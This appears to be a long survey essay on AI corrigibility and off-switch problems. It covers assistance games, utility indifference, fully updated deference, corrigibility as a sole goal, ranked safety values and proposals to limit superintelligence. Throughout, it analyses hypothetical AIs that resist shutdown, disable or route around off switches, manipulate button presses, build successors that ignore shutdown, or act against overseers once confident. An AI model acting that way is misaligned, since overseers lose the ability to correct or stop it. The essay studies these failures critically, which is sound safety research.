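Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. The probability that the action is good and she approves it is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent, and the probability that it is bad and she approves it is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 per cent. Waiting is worth 5.4 − 0.4, or 5, which is still better than acting. In general, waiting is now worth 10p − 1, which is less than the value of acting, 20p − 10, once p exceeds 0.9. At 95 per cent, for example, acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5. The robot in this example therefore stops waiting once its confidence that the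 action is good exceeds the human's accuracy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was sometimes right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer her a big red off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it. For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve, they derived a formula for the advantage of waiting over the best alternative:

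advantage = σ²S − |μ|C

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of U, and σ² is the variance of its belief, a measure of its doubt. S measures how strongly the human's willingness to approve rises with U, and C is the chance that she will overrule the robot's best guess. Learning reduces σ², and with it the part of the formula that favours waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that the belief follows a bell curve and shows that, for any belief and any pattern of human error, five statistics determine the robot's choice. A robot with no doubt never does best by waiting for someone whose judgement is noisy. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result in a later version of the model.

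Designers can't solve this by making the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

How much human error a robot will tolerate also depends on the stakes. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so there is a 90 per cent chance that she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right, but 40.5 − 41e if it is wrong with probability e. Once e passes about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better by booking without asking.

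The robot in the earlier example would tolerate a 10 per cent error rate at the same level of confidence. Rob tolerates less error because Alice would lose 45 on average from a mistaken refusal, but only 5 from a mistaken booking. Deference lasts much longer when a mistaken action would do more harm than a mistaken refusal. Suppose an AI is 99.9 per cent sure that an action is worth +10, but sees a 0.1 per cent chance that it is worth −2,000. Acting is worth 7.99, and waiting for someone who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth 8.79. An AI can therefore be almost certain and still have good reason to ask, provided it has considered the possible disaster.

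Neth also distinguished listening from obeying. If Alice's answers are wrong 2 per cent of the time, Rob loses nothing by hearing her, but he will book the hotel whatever she says. An off switch requires Rob to do as she says, and his uncertainty no longer gives him a reason to.

Rob might not even want to listen. The off-switch result resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that free information never makes an agent's decisions worse on average. Good's theorem assumes the agent maximises expected value and is certain it will revise its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. An AI designed to give extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it. A physical machine also can't be certain that it will always update its beliefs correctly.

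Russell's approach was meant to spare designers from having to write down people's preferences correctly, since an uncertain AI would defer anyway. Neth's most damaging point is that if people's signals can mislead, whether the AI defers depends on the probabilities it started with, and those may be just as hard to get right. Such an AI might still rarely ignore people, but designers would have to examine its beliefs before they could promise that it will defer.

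### What each side knows

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. A capable AI will often know things the human doesn't, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) finds that this can give the AI a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In their example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The code for the job is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Running it has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

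| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human has only her half of the information. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. This policy is worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human then knows that the code is modern whenever the AI asks, and she agrees only if she has version 2.0. This policy is worth 7/4 on average, and no other policy does as well.

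Garber and colleagues also proved in general that if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, there is a best policy in which the AI always defers. If instead the AI knows everything relevant that the human knows, there is a best policy in which it never defers. An AI that studies people is moving towards the second condition.

Giving the human more information can make an AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always waits when the human can see only the first digit. When she can see the full version number, the best policy is for the AI to run one type of code without asking. The pair's average score rises from 1 to 4/3, though the human makes fewer of the decisions. Letting the AI send her a short message can have the same effect. The AI is guaranteed to always be able to defer without lowering the score only if it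 can tell her everything it has observed.

These results assume a single decision, a rational human and a shared reward, and Garber and colleagues left open how often such cases arise in practice. A shared reward might also omit something people care about, such as keeping the decision in their own hands, so the policy with the best score might not be the one they would choose.

### Obedience falls over time

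The off-switch game takes the robot's doubt as given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that has to reduce its doubt by observing the orders people give it.

In each round a human orders the robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot decides whether to comply. Every action has ten features, and its value is the sum of those features, each multiplied by the weight the human gives it. She knows her weights, and the robot infers them from her orders. She makes mistakes, but the more value a mistake would lose, the less likely she is to make it. Milli and colleagues measured the robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows an order, and how much more reward it earned than a robot that follows every order.

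As the robot learned, it earned more than the obedient robot, by a margin that approached the maximum possible. It also became less obedient, until it followed an order only when that order was the best available. The two trends go together because a robot can't improve on someone's orders while following all of them. A more error-prone human eventually gained more from the robot's independence but had to wait longer, because her orders were weaker evidence of what she wanted.

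Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model of the human, acting on its average estimate of her preference weights, never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys her. The two do equally well if she never makes a mistake. They concluded that in the long term robots should decide for themselves when to follow orders. For example, a car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

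They also wanted robots to lean towards obedience early on, and found that whether a robot does so depends on how it learns. One robot in their study adopts whichever weights would make the human's orders most likely. It follows her first order as long as some set of weights would make that order the best choice. The theoretically optimal robot may refuse it, because its starting beliefs can outweigh a single order.

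### When the model is wrong

All of this assumes the robot has the right list of things people might care about. Suppose a delivery robot thinks its owner cares only about speed and cost, but she also cares about not waking the neighbours. She orders it to take a slower, more expensive route. No weighting of speed and cost would justify this order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and ignores it.

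In the simulations, robots that lacked some relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still reached the full advantage in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore advised designers to include too many features rather than too few.

They also proposed a check in which the robot follows every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. For each order separately, the robot tests whether any weights would have led it to choose the same action. If it often finds none, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it should go on obeying. The check improved the performance of robots that lacked features and did not hurt those with a complete list.

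*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that this check would miss. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.) Suppose the robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human orders the good one every time. The robot predicts her orders perfectly, passes the check, and performs the bad one from then on. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

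Carey's main example involves a single wrong sign. A number θ, equally likely to be 0 or 1, represents what the human wants. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to her, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe alternative is always worth 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers typed a plus instead of the minus. A robot with this error calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it prefers that action to the safe one whatever she says and however much it learns about θ. In 5 per cent of cases the robot has the error and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is about −1.

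An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because a faulty robot is sure that stopping would be a mistake. Carey then considered a robot whose code forces it to stop on command. The human orders the safe action, then orders a shutdown. A sound robot obeys the first order and scores 1. A faulty one ignores it but has to stop before it does any damage, and scores 0. The average is now 0.9. The protection fails again if the robot can find a course of action that prevents anyone from giving it the command, because a faulty robot expects to gain by taking it.

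This doesn't contradict the theorems, which assume that the robot draws correct conclusions from what it sees. It shows that they offer no protection when the robot draws wrong ones, which is when people would most want to switch it off.

The trouble can also arise without a programming error. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac described a robot and a human who take turns to build a shape from blocks, starting from two that are already stacked. One possible shape needs one more block at the side. The other needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The human wants the first shape, so she puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that she acts as though she were working alone, so she would certainly make this move if she wanted the first shape and would make it half the time if she wanted the second. If the robot started out 30 per cent confident that she wanted the first shape,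 it is now only 46 per cent confident, so it finishes the second. If she puts a block on top instead, it also finishes the second. Whenever the robot's starting confidence in her real goal is below a third, nothing she does can stop it from building the wrong shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remedy this with a robot that expects people to choose actions that show what they want. The robot infers that someone who wanted the second shape could have made that clear by building upwards, so a block at the side must mean the first. The two proved that, for a special class of games, one round of such reasoning gives the best possible strategy. The human can then convey any goal on the robot's list of possible goals, whatever the robot believed at first. But the robot might misread a person who wanted the second shape and happened to start at the side, and the human cannot convey a goal that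 is not on the list.

### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky objected in *Problem of fully updated deference* (around 2017) that the approach fails even if the AI learns perfectly well. He considered an AI that is unsure which of several goals is its true one and believes that people know. Suppose there are three equally likely goals, and success at one is worthless by the standards of the other two. The AI can achieve 100 if it pursues the right goal, so it can expect about 33 if it guesses. People working without it can achieve 60, so it should let them switch it off and carry on by themselves, as Russell would predict.

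But the AI can also refuse to be switched off, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal. This is worth 100, minus any value lost through the study, so it beats being switched off unless that loss is very large. The AI can work this out while it is still unsure which goal is right, so it has a reason to resist now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned of this. In their game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information, but a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

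People may not mind the AI deferring to them less if it ends up with the right goal. The danger is that the AI is uncertain about only some of what it has got wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander gave an example in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022); CHAI is Russell's research centre. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, which it thinks is probably blue. People try to switch it off, pointing out that if it stops, they will at least get the colour right. The AI has doubts about the colour but none about making paperclips, so it asks what their favourite colour is, learns that it is red, and goes ahead with red paperclips.

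The AI is willing to be switched off only because it thinks that people's behaviour follows the true goal, which also means it can learn the goal by watching them. Yudkowsky considered making the AI believe that it can't learn any more this way, but then it would have no reason to defer to them. An AI that can't resolve its doubt will eventually average over the possible goals and act as though it had one fixed goal. It will also resist changes to its rule for learning goals, just as an AI with a fixed goal resists changes to that goal.

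A theorem by Elliott Thornley describes the resulting behaviour more generally. It applies to agents that have consistent preferences and care about a shutdown button only because of what pressing it leads to. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably prevent people from pressing it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the theorem but questions whether it supports the stronger claim that shutdown will be catastrophically difficult.

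In an exchange that Alexander published with his article, Russell replied to Yudkowsky that continuing to observe is itself an action, so the off-switch result applies to it. If the AI might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line while it observes, it should ask whether it may continue. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, nobody needs to stop it. This is a good answer when people's objections are relevant to everything the AI cares about, but it doesn't help with the paperclip AI, which would treat their objection as information about colour.

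Russell replied that the paperclip AI could exist only if its designers had given zero probability to everything that people want. If the AI started with a broad enough set of possibilities, he expected it to move gradually towards the truth, and to be cautious and ask permission in the meantime. He added that an AI whose final goal gave people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had would probably still serve them much better than they could manage on their own.

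Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could come so close. He thought every learning rule anyone knows how to write down would settle far from human values, even after the AI had gathered all the evidence it considered worth gathering. An AI can reach that point long before it is certain. He agreed with Russell that a rule for learning people's values is probably much simpler than a full description of them, and that the search for one is progress. But unless the rule were perfect, the AI would need correction and refuse it.

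Alexander thought the dispute came down to whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that no evidence would correct. In the small models, no amount of learning corrects Carey's wrong sign or a missing feature, but the robots with too many features did reach the right answer, which gives some support to Russell's broad starting point. These examples each have only a handful of possible goals or features, so they can't settle how a far more complex AI would turn out.

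### Success, or the loss of a safeguard

Yudkowsky's own 2001 plan had much the same end point, the Bayesian Boundary, past which the AI no longer learns anything from what its programmers say. Russell also accepts that an AI already certain of the human's decision is indifferent between waiting for it and acting on it. Garber and colleagues' result about an AI that knows everything the human knows generalizes the same idea.

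In an assistance game, though, deference can end much earlier. The robot with the 10 per cent threshold expects some of the human's words to be wrong, so it stops waiting when it is 90 per cent sure, long before it can predict her every word. Yudkowsky's 2001 design called for the AI to share its programmers' valid reasons as well as predict their words. He later argued that an AI can have a reason to resist its programmers as soon as it foresees crossing the Boundary.

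Milli and colleagues see the end of routine obedience as an achievement, because by then the robot serves people better than it would by following their orders. The younger Yudkowsky would have agreed. The later Yudkowsky saw it as the loss of a safeguard that people need in case the AI's model is wrong. Both descriptions can fit the same behaviour. Two AIs might each be 99 per cent sure that a plan is good, one because it understands people and the other because it has left something out of its model of them. Both will calculate the same small benefit from waiting. If someone then reaches for the off switch, both will conclude that she is probably mistaken, but only the first will be right.

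Yudkowsky wanted the second AI to see her attempt as a sign that its conclusions would still be wrong after it had considered all the evidence, including the attempt. That is hard because an AI normally expects its beliefs to improve when it learns something. He compared the problem to a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. He suggested that work on the puzzle might help, but he had no solution.

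Another possibility is to stop basing the AI's obedience on its uncertainty about what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but has the human send the AI both her preferences about its actions and an instruction about whether to shut down. The AI's preferences about one should not depend on its preferences about the other. Becoming surer that an action is good would then give it no reason to ignore the instruction. But its designers would have to supply the wish to follow the instruction separately, because that wish would no longer come from the AI's uncertainty.

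## The case for keeping the AI under correction

An AI that defers to people because it is unsure what they want has less reason to defer as it learns. Some researchers therefore want it to accept correction for a reason that learning doesn't weaken. They call this disposition corrigibility, a technical term that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in *Corrigibility* (2015). Yudkowsky co-wrote the paper fourteen years after he had planned for an AI that would outgrow its programmers.

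They asked four things of a corrigible AI:

- It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off, and preferably helps.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it as it rewrites itself or builds other systems, so anything it builds must be corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues thought that failing to meet these conditions was reason enough to give up on a project.

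Uncertainty about its goals wouldn't be enough to make an AI accept correction. Suppose an AI wants to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction but isn't sure what produces it. Its programmers expect to be able to stop it by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The AI would want to know whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. Penalties for deception wouldn't work either. An AI that could gain by misleading its programmers would look for a way to do it that the penalties didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted an AI that had no incentive to mislead anyone.

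### Making the AI indifferent to its off switch

The crudest kind of correction is a shutdown button. In a simple model, the AI acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the AI acts again. If they don't press it, the AI should pursue its normal goal, which may be flawed. If they do, it should pursue a second goal, to shut down safely.

The difficulty is deciding how much the second goal, shutting down on command, should be worth. Suppose the AI expects its normal work to be worth 100. If shutting down is worth 20, the AI will sacrifice some of its work to keep people from pressing the shutdown button. If shutting down is worth 200, the AI will try to make them press it, perhaps by doing something harmful. A value of 100 removes both incentives, but only until the AI's prospects change. If it wins a lottery and expects 150, it again has a reason to keep people away from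 the button.

Armstrong had already suggested a remedy. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would find it only slightly harder to defect, because it could take control of the detonator first. He proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the AI receives compensation whenever someone presses the button. For a first action a, the compensation is

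f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

where U_N scores the normal goal and U_S scores a safe shutdown. If the AI expects 100 from its work and 20 from shutting down, the compensation is 80. If its prospects rise to 150, the compensation rises to 130. The AI therefore expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, and won't pay anything to influence the decision. It also shuts down properly when the time comes, because by then the compensation is fixed and only the quality of the shutdown can still affect its score.

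As a side effect, the AI can have a reason to get the button pressed when things go badly. Before it knows whether the button will be pressed, it judges each action by what would follow if nobody pressed it. Suppose a coin toss will give the AI 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the AI would value the toss at 10. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this.

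### Why its successors may ignore the button

They were less hopeful about a second fault, which matters more for an AI that rewrites itself. Suppose the AI is starting a construction project and has to write software to run the heavy machinery. It can make the machinery stop when someone presses the button, but this takes a little extra work. With some illustrative figures, its choice looks like this:

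| | Machinery that obeys the button | Machinery that ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work if nobody presses it | 99 | 100 |
| Value of the shutdown if someone does | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if someone presses it | 99 | 100 |

A shutdown that leaves the machinery running is a disaster under the second goal, but the compensation grows just enough to cancel the loss. The AI therefore scores one point higher with the disobedient machinery, whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the saving and however bad the failed shutdown. The AI will obey the button itself, but it won't give up anything to make its successors obey. Armstrong's own version avoids this fault, but it makes the AI act as though it held false beliefs, so the AI may take bad gambles.

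According to *Utility indifference*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, part of the goal is that the AI should want to keep the switch working even when it can modify itself. The compensation formula achieves this only when keeping the switch has no downside for the AI. After the AI has rewritten itself many times, the switch could disappear because the AI has no reason to keep the code for it, as Yudkowsky expected would happen to a prohibition with no purpose.

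An obvious repair is to make the AI value obedient successors, but then it needs to know how much to value them. If preserving the shutdown button takes priority over everything else, the AI may use enormous resources checking repeatedly that the button still works. If that priority has a limit, a large enough saving will outweigh keeping the button. The meaning of "shut down" is also unclear for an AI halfway through constructing a building. Stopping the cranes at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the building safely might keep part of the AI running for days.

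### Seeing itself as its makers see it

Soares and colleagues would have preferred an AI that understood it might be flawed, but they had no formal account of one. Yudkowsky calls building such an AI the hard problem of corrigibility. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* proposes that the AI should think about itself as its programmers think about it. They regard it as unfinished, expect to have made mistakes that they want to find and correct, and don't want it to do anything drastic or strange without asking. If the AI calculates that some action would be enormously valuable, it should suspect that the calculation is one of those mistakes and ask them about the plan. If it then predicts their answer, it should suspect that prediction too, and still ask.

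The last step departs from the 2001 design. In that design, an AI past the Bayesian Boundary could act on its own prediction of what its programmers would say. Under causal validity semantics, the AI was supposed to treat its code as the work of fallible people, but a mature AI would eventually make the repairs itself. Under the later proposal, the programmers must remain able to watch the AI and correct it directly.

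Adding more uncertainty doesn't produce this attitude. An AI that regards its programmers as evidence about the right goal might take them apart, study them molecule by molecule, and then act on its formula's result. The AI has to doubt the formula as well, and nobody knows how to express that doubt without giving the AI one more quantity to average over.

The problem of keeping an AI under correction is attractive because it may have a simple solution. Human values are full of details peculiar to humans, but aliens building an AI, or an AI building another AI, would probably want the same humility from it. The AI could even work out some of what is required by imagining that it was prone to errors and building a smaller AI, then asking how it would want that AI to behave.

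Testing the result would be difficult because an AI might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then draw unforeseen conclusions from the same principle when it became more intelligent. Arbital advises keeping many specific safeguards, such as a suspend button that survives the AI's reflection on itself, and treating the general principle as a second line of defence.

### Correction as the only goal

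Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would make staying under human correction an AI's only goal. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose an AI whose overriding aim is to empower certain people, its principals, to guide, correct and control it. If a principal asked for coffee, the AI would make sure that she wanted it hot and black and that nobody would mind, then fetch it in a way that was easy to interrupt. It would also help her change its values if she wanted to.

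Harms opposes adding ethics as a second goal because training would probably give the AI a slightly wrong version of ethics. The AI would then have a reason to defend that version, as Yudkowsky's AI defended G3. Harms hopes that an AI trained only for corrigibility, even if it turned out only mostly corrigible, would want its principals to find and fix its remaining faults, and so would tend to improve. An AI that wanted 60 per cent paperclips and 40 per cent staples would have no such wish to change.

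An AI may instead become less corrigible as it grows more competent, because competence at almost anything requires learning to protect itself and its plans from interference. A corrigible AI has to learn this too, but with an exception for its principals, and the general habit may weaken the exception. Wilbin, who interviewed Harms in October 2025, said that essentially no empirical work had tested the proposal.

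Harms has since become more pessimistic about parts of the corrigibility approach. He had defined power mathematically so that an AI could try to increase its principals' power, but he later found that a term he had subtracted as a baseline would reward the AI for ruining the world. He also decided that the idea of a near miss was misleading, because an AI that behaves almost perfectly might need a completely different design, rather than small corrections, to behave perfectly. Testing might also remove the symptoms of a fault without removing the fault. A mechanic can drive a car to check that a grinding engine is fixed, but developers can't safely test a superintelligence that way. Harms still considers corrigibility the best target available.

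Not all of his supporters want corrigibility to be permanent. Bayesian Investor's *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024) defends it as a way to gain time while the risk from AI is acute, and leaves open whether it makes sense in the long term. Harms has suggested that the principals might ask a corrigible superintelligence how to build a truly friendly one. If they did, corrigible AI would be a stage on the way to something like Yudkowsky's original aim, and people would decide when to move on.

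### Ranking obedience above usefulness

Harms would give the AI a single goal, while the computer scientist Aran Nayebi would give it five, in a strict order. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) puts deference to people first, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The goals' weights are far enough apart that the AI can never make up for a loss of deference by doing better on the others.

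Suppose the AI's five goals have weights of 14, 7, 6, 5 and 1, with deference weighted 14. The AI scores +1 for deference if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts without it, so acting without approval lowers its total score by 2 × 14, or 28. Scores for truthfulness and usefulness can range from −1 to +1, and scores for the other two goals from −1 to 0. The most the AI could gain on these four goals together is 7 + 12 + 5 + 2, or 26, so it waits.

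Nayebi's AI waits for its overseer however confident it becomes and however error-prone the overseer is, because its design rewards waiting itself rather than what the AI expects to learn from it. Constant deference need not make an AI less useful if it can explain what it knows. In the file-deletion game described earlier, a human and an AI did best if the AI ran legacy code without asking, which scored 7/4 on average, while always waiting scored 1. But Nayebi's AI can also send messages. If it truthfully told the human which kind of code it had, she could approve exactly the runs that would help her, and the average would be 2.

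Nayebi stipulates that any system the AI creates must inherit the same five goals. This meets the condition that utility indifference failed, but it does so by fixing the successor's goals in advance, so it works only as long as nobody alters them. Once someone does, no general method can determine whether the resulting AI will ever break the rules. Suppose such a method existed. For any computer program, an engineer could build an AI that breaks the rules if and only if the program eventually stops. The engineer could then use the method to find out whether any given program stops, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no method can do that. Nayebi shows that an inspector can still check an AI over a fixed number of steps.

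His guarantee for a series of decisions is also narrower than it first appears. He requires each of three safety margins to be larger than a bound on what later rewards could add. One margin can't exceed the fourth weight, while the bound includes all the weights, so his conditions can all hold only if the AI values a reward one step away less than a ninth as much as the same reward now. An AI that short-sighted would have trouble carrying out a plan of any length.

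Nayebi thinks the remaining work is mainly the ordinary machine-learning task of accurately measuring qualities like truthfulness and deference. This may be harder than it sounds, since an AI that maximises a faulty measure of truthfulness could mislead people while scoring perfectly. But his ranking removes one danger of the assistance game, because the AI no longer has a reason to act without asking when it becomes surer that an action is good.

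### Limiting the AI instead of its motives

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, also argue for limiting how far an AI may surpass people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future, and that they think every leading laboratory should be willing to commit to the same. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Laboratories would need safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

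Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond people's control if it was vastly beyond their understanding, so their reasoning doesn't depend on the AI having bad goals. Their position is stronger than that of Soares and colleagues, who wanted correction because an AI's goals might be wrong. Altman and Brockman seem to value control for its own sake, so for them even proof that an AI was Friendly wouldn't settle whether to let it outgrow people.

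In 2001, Yudkowsky told designers to assume that nobody could restrain a self-improving AI. Altman and Brockman want laboratories not to build an AI that nobody could restrain. If this works, people can still correct the AI even if its motives turn out to be faulty. In the meantime, they give up whatever a more capable AI could have done for them, such as finding treatments for diseases. The limit also has to bind every developer who could exceed it, because one that refused could remove the protection for everyone.

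On the same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Yudkowsky's controlled ascent had much the same purpose.

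### Mistaken and malign overseers

All of these proposals leave the important decisions to people, who may make them badly. Nayebi proved that an AI can satisfy his conditions for accepting correction and still do more harm than good, or violate them and do more good than harm. To guarantee that his own design benefits people, he has to assume an overseer who switches the AI off whenever her evidence suggests that its plan is worse than a shutdown.

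Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI makes people less vigilant. Someone who approves one step after another stops paying close attention. She also gets less practice at the work, so she is less able to recognise a mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Experienced programmers who supervise AI agents already take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes.

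Mitchell and colleagues draw partly on research into older kinds of automation, so the size of the effect for much more capable AI is uncertain. They suggest rotating overseers, preserving their skills through practice, and adding pauses that make them think. But their argument is awkward for a design like Nayebi's, because an AI that asks permission for every action may wear down the vigilance that his guarantee requires.

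Malicious overseers are a greater danger. Under Harms's proposal, an AI told by its principals to build a biological weapon should check repeatedly that they understand the consequences, and then build it. Harms thinks misuse is probably the greatest flaw in his proposal. He imagines the AI being overseen by perhaps five wise and stable people chosen by different governments, and says developers should abandon the plan if nobody can be trusted with the role. Hibbard raised the same problem in 2003, when he predicted that the owners of the largest AIs would choose those AIs' goals.

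In 2001, Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to defer to its programmers because a mature one could repair most human mistakes. He found it hard to imagine a catastrophic error that the AI would notice and its programmers would ignore, "unless the humans are malicious or adversarial". Malicious programmers don't want to repair the damage and may use their power of correction to prevent anyone else from doing so, and a fully corrigible AI would help them.

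### Independence by degrees

Anthropic wants its AI, Claude, to accept correction without being fully obedient. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses the document in training, so it "directly shapes Claude's behavior", according to the company's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), although Anthropic acknowledges that the results may fall short of it.

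Anthropic wants Claude to put what it calls broad safety ahead of ethics when the two conflict. Broad safety mainly means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present period of AI development. Anthropic gives it priority because training is imperfect, so Claude might have bad values or mistaken beliefs without realising it, and people can't yet check an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to find out. Anthropic doesn't think oversight ultimately matters more than doing right. If people could be confident that Claude would resist oversight only when that was right, safety wouldn't need special priority.

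That reason comes from uncertainty about Claude, but Anthropic doesn't want the priority to depend on Claude's own uncertainty. Russell's robot would stop waiting once it was confident, whereas Claude should accept correction even when it is confident that its overseers are wrong, and even if it is right. Anthropic accepts that this will sometimes lead to a worse outcome.

Claude may still object and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, even if Anthropic asks. But it may not use deception or sabotage to get its way, or resist shutdown or retraining. If it has strong evidence that someone has stolen it, or that Anthropic itself is guilty of extreme misconduct, it should stop helping and become passive. This gives people more protection from malign overseers than Harms's design does, because the overseers can't get Claude to make a weapon just by ordering it to. The protection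 is incomplete, because overseers who control the training could try to remove Claude's objections, and Claude isn't supposed to stop them.

Anthropic and Harms disagree most directly about whether an AI should have values of its own. Harms expects such values to give it a reason to resist correction. Anthropic worries that an AI trained only to conform would have no good values to guide it if it ever stopped conforming. It wants to train for both safety and good values, each as insurance in case the training for the other fails. Both arguments are plausible, and the answer may depend on which kind of training fails more often. Harms's fear would come true if Claude's values were slightly wrong and its priority on safety weakened, and Anthropic's would come true if a purely corrigible AI lost its corrigibility or had malign principals.

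Anthropic expects to let AI do more on its own judgement as trust grows. That trust could come from better ways of examining an AI's motives and reasoning, better communication between people and AI, and experience of how AI behaves. Anthropic considers giving AI high-stakes power that nobody can take back a much larger step, and wants to avoid it now wherever possible. The distinction is useful because giving an AI too much independence does less harm if people can withdraw it.

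But that power to withdraw can fade without anyone deciding to give it up. If an AI runs a power grid for ten years and the engineers who used to run it retire, people may keep the legal right to take the work back but lose the ability to do it. The effects that Mitchell and colleagues describe would make each extension harder to reverse than it looked at the start. Somebody also has to judge when there is enough evidence for the next extension. If the developer does this, it will be judging a product it sells, and a more independent AI is often worth more.

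### Evidence that an AI is ready

Of Yudkowsky's proposals, the wisdom tournament came closest to a test for independence. In it, an AI imagines solving a problem without some of its knowledge. In the hardest version, the AI considers how it would behave with unreliable hardware, random changes to its software, false information about facts and ethics, tempting arguments that the end justifies the means, and an instinct to kill and destroy. If it remained Friendly despite all this, he thought its builders would have done superbly.

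Yudkowsky based the standard on his own experience. Several times, something he hadn't prepared for had overturned his whole philosophy, and each time he had remained altruistic. An AI whose designers knew about those problems could pass the same tests simply because they had built in the answers, so the AI was not allowed to use hindsight. If it asked how it would have solved a problem before it had causal validity semantics, it couldn't answer by giving itself causal validity semantics. It had to find a general habit of thought that it could plausibly have had at the time. Yudkowsky would trust an AI to act for people only when everyone agreed that it was more likely than he or any other human candidate to survive the next such shock.

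Because a damaged copy of the AI might escape even from a sealed program, he suggested a "shadowself", an imagined version whose thoughts the AI could read but which couldn't read the AI's. The AI would halt the exercise if the shadowself tried to influence the real world. It would build one set of safeguards for problems twice as bad as expected and another for problems ten times as bad. If the first set failed even once, that would be a signal to give up on wisdom tournaments, perhaps permanently.

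An AI would probably learn a good deal from the tournament, but the result is weak evidence for anyone else because the AI both runs the test and reports the result. An AI that misunderstood itself would predict its own behaviour wrongly. Yudkowsky also considered such tournaments a task for mature AIs, so people would need another reason to trust the AI before it began.

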